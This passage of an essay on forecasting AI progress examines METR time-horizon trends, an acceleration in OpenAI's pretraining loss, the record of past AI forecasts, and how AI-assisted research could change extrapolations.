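Errors in the human times distort the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertain timings and for people who had failed at a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but an error that raises every horizon by the same percentage does not change the trend's slope.

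Each doubling may also not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

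The best models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the rapid growth in 2024 but can't explain the later growth from one hour to 27 hours.

Measuring tasks in hours may stop making sense when the tasks are very long. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split them up. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, suspects that most software projects lasting many months can be split up too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she suggests that models able to do 80-hour tasks consistently might make progress on projects of almost any size, though probably not perfectly. Time horizons of 100 and 1,000 hours could then describe much the same ability.

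### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss has a more stable unit. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Someone who extended the first line would have expected hardly any change during 2026.

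Standard scaling laws would also have suggested a slowdown. They relate loss L to the amount of computation used in training, C:

L = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

L∞ is the floor on the loss, and A and α are positive constants. If computation grows by the same percentage every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage, as costs do under Moore's law. The loss therefore falls by a smaller amount each year.

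Loss would fall seven times as fast only if the yearly growth factor of computation, counting better algorithms as extra computation, rose to its seventh power. A company that had been quadrupling its computation each year would need to multiply it by about 16,000 each year, while one that had almost stalled, at 1.5 times a year, would need a factor of only 17. The second case is far more believable, so it matters whether OpenAI's pretraining had been making normal progress before the break.

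OpenAI's recent progress may not mark a lasting change in the trend. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Some evidence supports this. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5, so OpenAI had already shown that a bigger model could do better. If the company was mostly catching up, extrapolating its recent progress would repeat the mistake of extrapolating the collapse in DNA sequencing costs beyond 2011.

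The break could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the score, and the sample of unseen text is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR estimates the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how the two lines are fitted.

A fixed sample of text doesn't guarantee a good measure of capability, either. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale, a gap due largely to reinforcement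 learning.

Loss and test scores have therefore changed pace at different times. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. The fourth measure showed no break, but it had only about a year of earlier data. OpenAI's loss did not start falling faster then, but it did in 2026. Techkoll reports no matching break that year in either Epoch AI's capability index or METR's. Forecasters who watched only loss or only test scores would have missed one of these changes.

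### How AI forecasts have scored

Some published AI forecasts have been precise enough to check, and these have missed in both directions. In 2025 they were too optimistic about the pace. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which could have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes.

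In a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), Aaron Staley pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software problems, was about 75%. The scenario *AI 2027* had expected 85% for that month. The best score was roughly 64% when the scenario came out, so models had made about half of the expected gain.

Cotra's forecasts of AI time horizons at the end of 2026 are a good test of how judgement compares with extrapolating a trend. In January, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is only two and a half months newer than Opus 4.5. In March, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

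The January forecast looks better so far. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, November's 27 hours would grow to about 35 by the end of the year, which is within the original range. The estimate that prompted the revision had a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence for such a large change. However, Cotra's higher forecast was for tasks like those in METR's old set, and the models might have scored higher on those than on the new ones.

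More recently, forecasters have underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that in August even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making AI progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. They now infer from a METR study of Anthropic that the speedup is at least that large. This error is less certain than an error in forecasting a SWE-bench score, because the speedup is itself an estimate.

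It is impossible to say whether forecasters generally expect too much or too little AI progress, because there are so few forecasts and most come from people who follow AI closely. There is not yet an AI equivalent of the thousands of hindcasts on cost records.

A good forecast of a test score can still be a poor forecast of useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates from test scores the length of task that models should manage 80% of the time, and compares the results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap must come from comparing different kinds of tasks, but METR's results point the same way. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

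### AI that speeds up its own development

Larger databases of AI capabilities, such as Epoch AI's, should make some of these forecasts steadier. Combining many tests makes the result less sensitive to any one set of tasks and lets the record continue after a test becomes too easy. Separate records for each company can also help explain why progress speeds up or slows down.

Testing each model on a hundred exams instead of ten gives a better estimate of its ability, but it doesn't extend the record further back in time. Ten companies also don't provide ten independent histories, because they use similar chips and copy one another's methods.

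The more serious objection is that AI now contributes to its own development, so past rates of progress may be a poor guide even if they are measured well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues put METR's plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times.

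Large-scale reinforcement learning is another possible explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising roughly twice as fast in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had in 2024, when AI models were too weak to help much with research. Each company sped up once, and both may simply have benefited from reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. The pattern is hard to see in the overall frontier, which follows whichever company is ahead.

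The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. The table extends the 27-hour horizon in three ways. In the last row, research by AI makes each doubling take 10% less time than the one before.

| Assumption | Time horizon after one year | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a seven-month doubling | 89 hours | 290 hours |
| Constant 3.6-month doubling | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
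| Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |

After one year, the last two forecasts differ by a factor of about 1.4, which is less than GPT-5's score moved when the tasks changed in January. Better measurement would therefore be valuable for forecasts that short, because without it nobody could tell from the time horizons alone which assumption was right. After two years, the forecasts differ by a factor of 14, and which one is closer depends mainly on whether AI keeps accelerating research.

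That makes data on how AI companies do their research more useful than another set of test scores. METR saw some of this data at Anthropic, but found that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.
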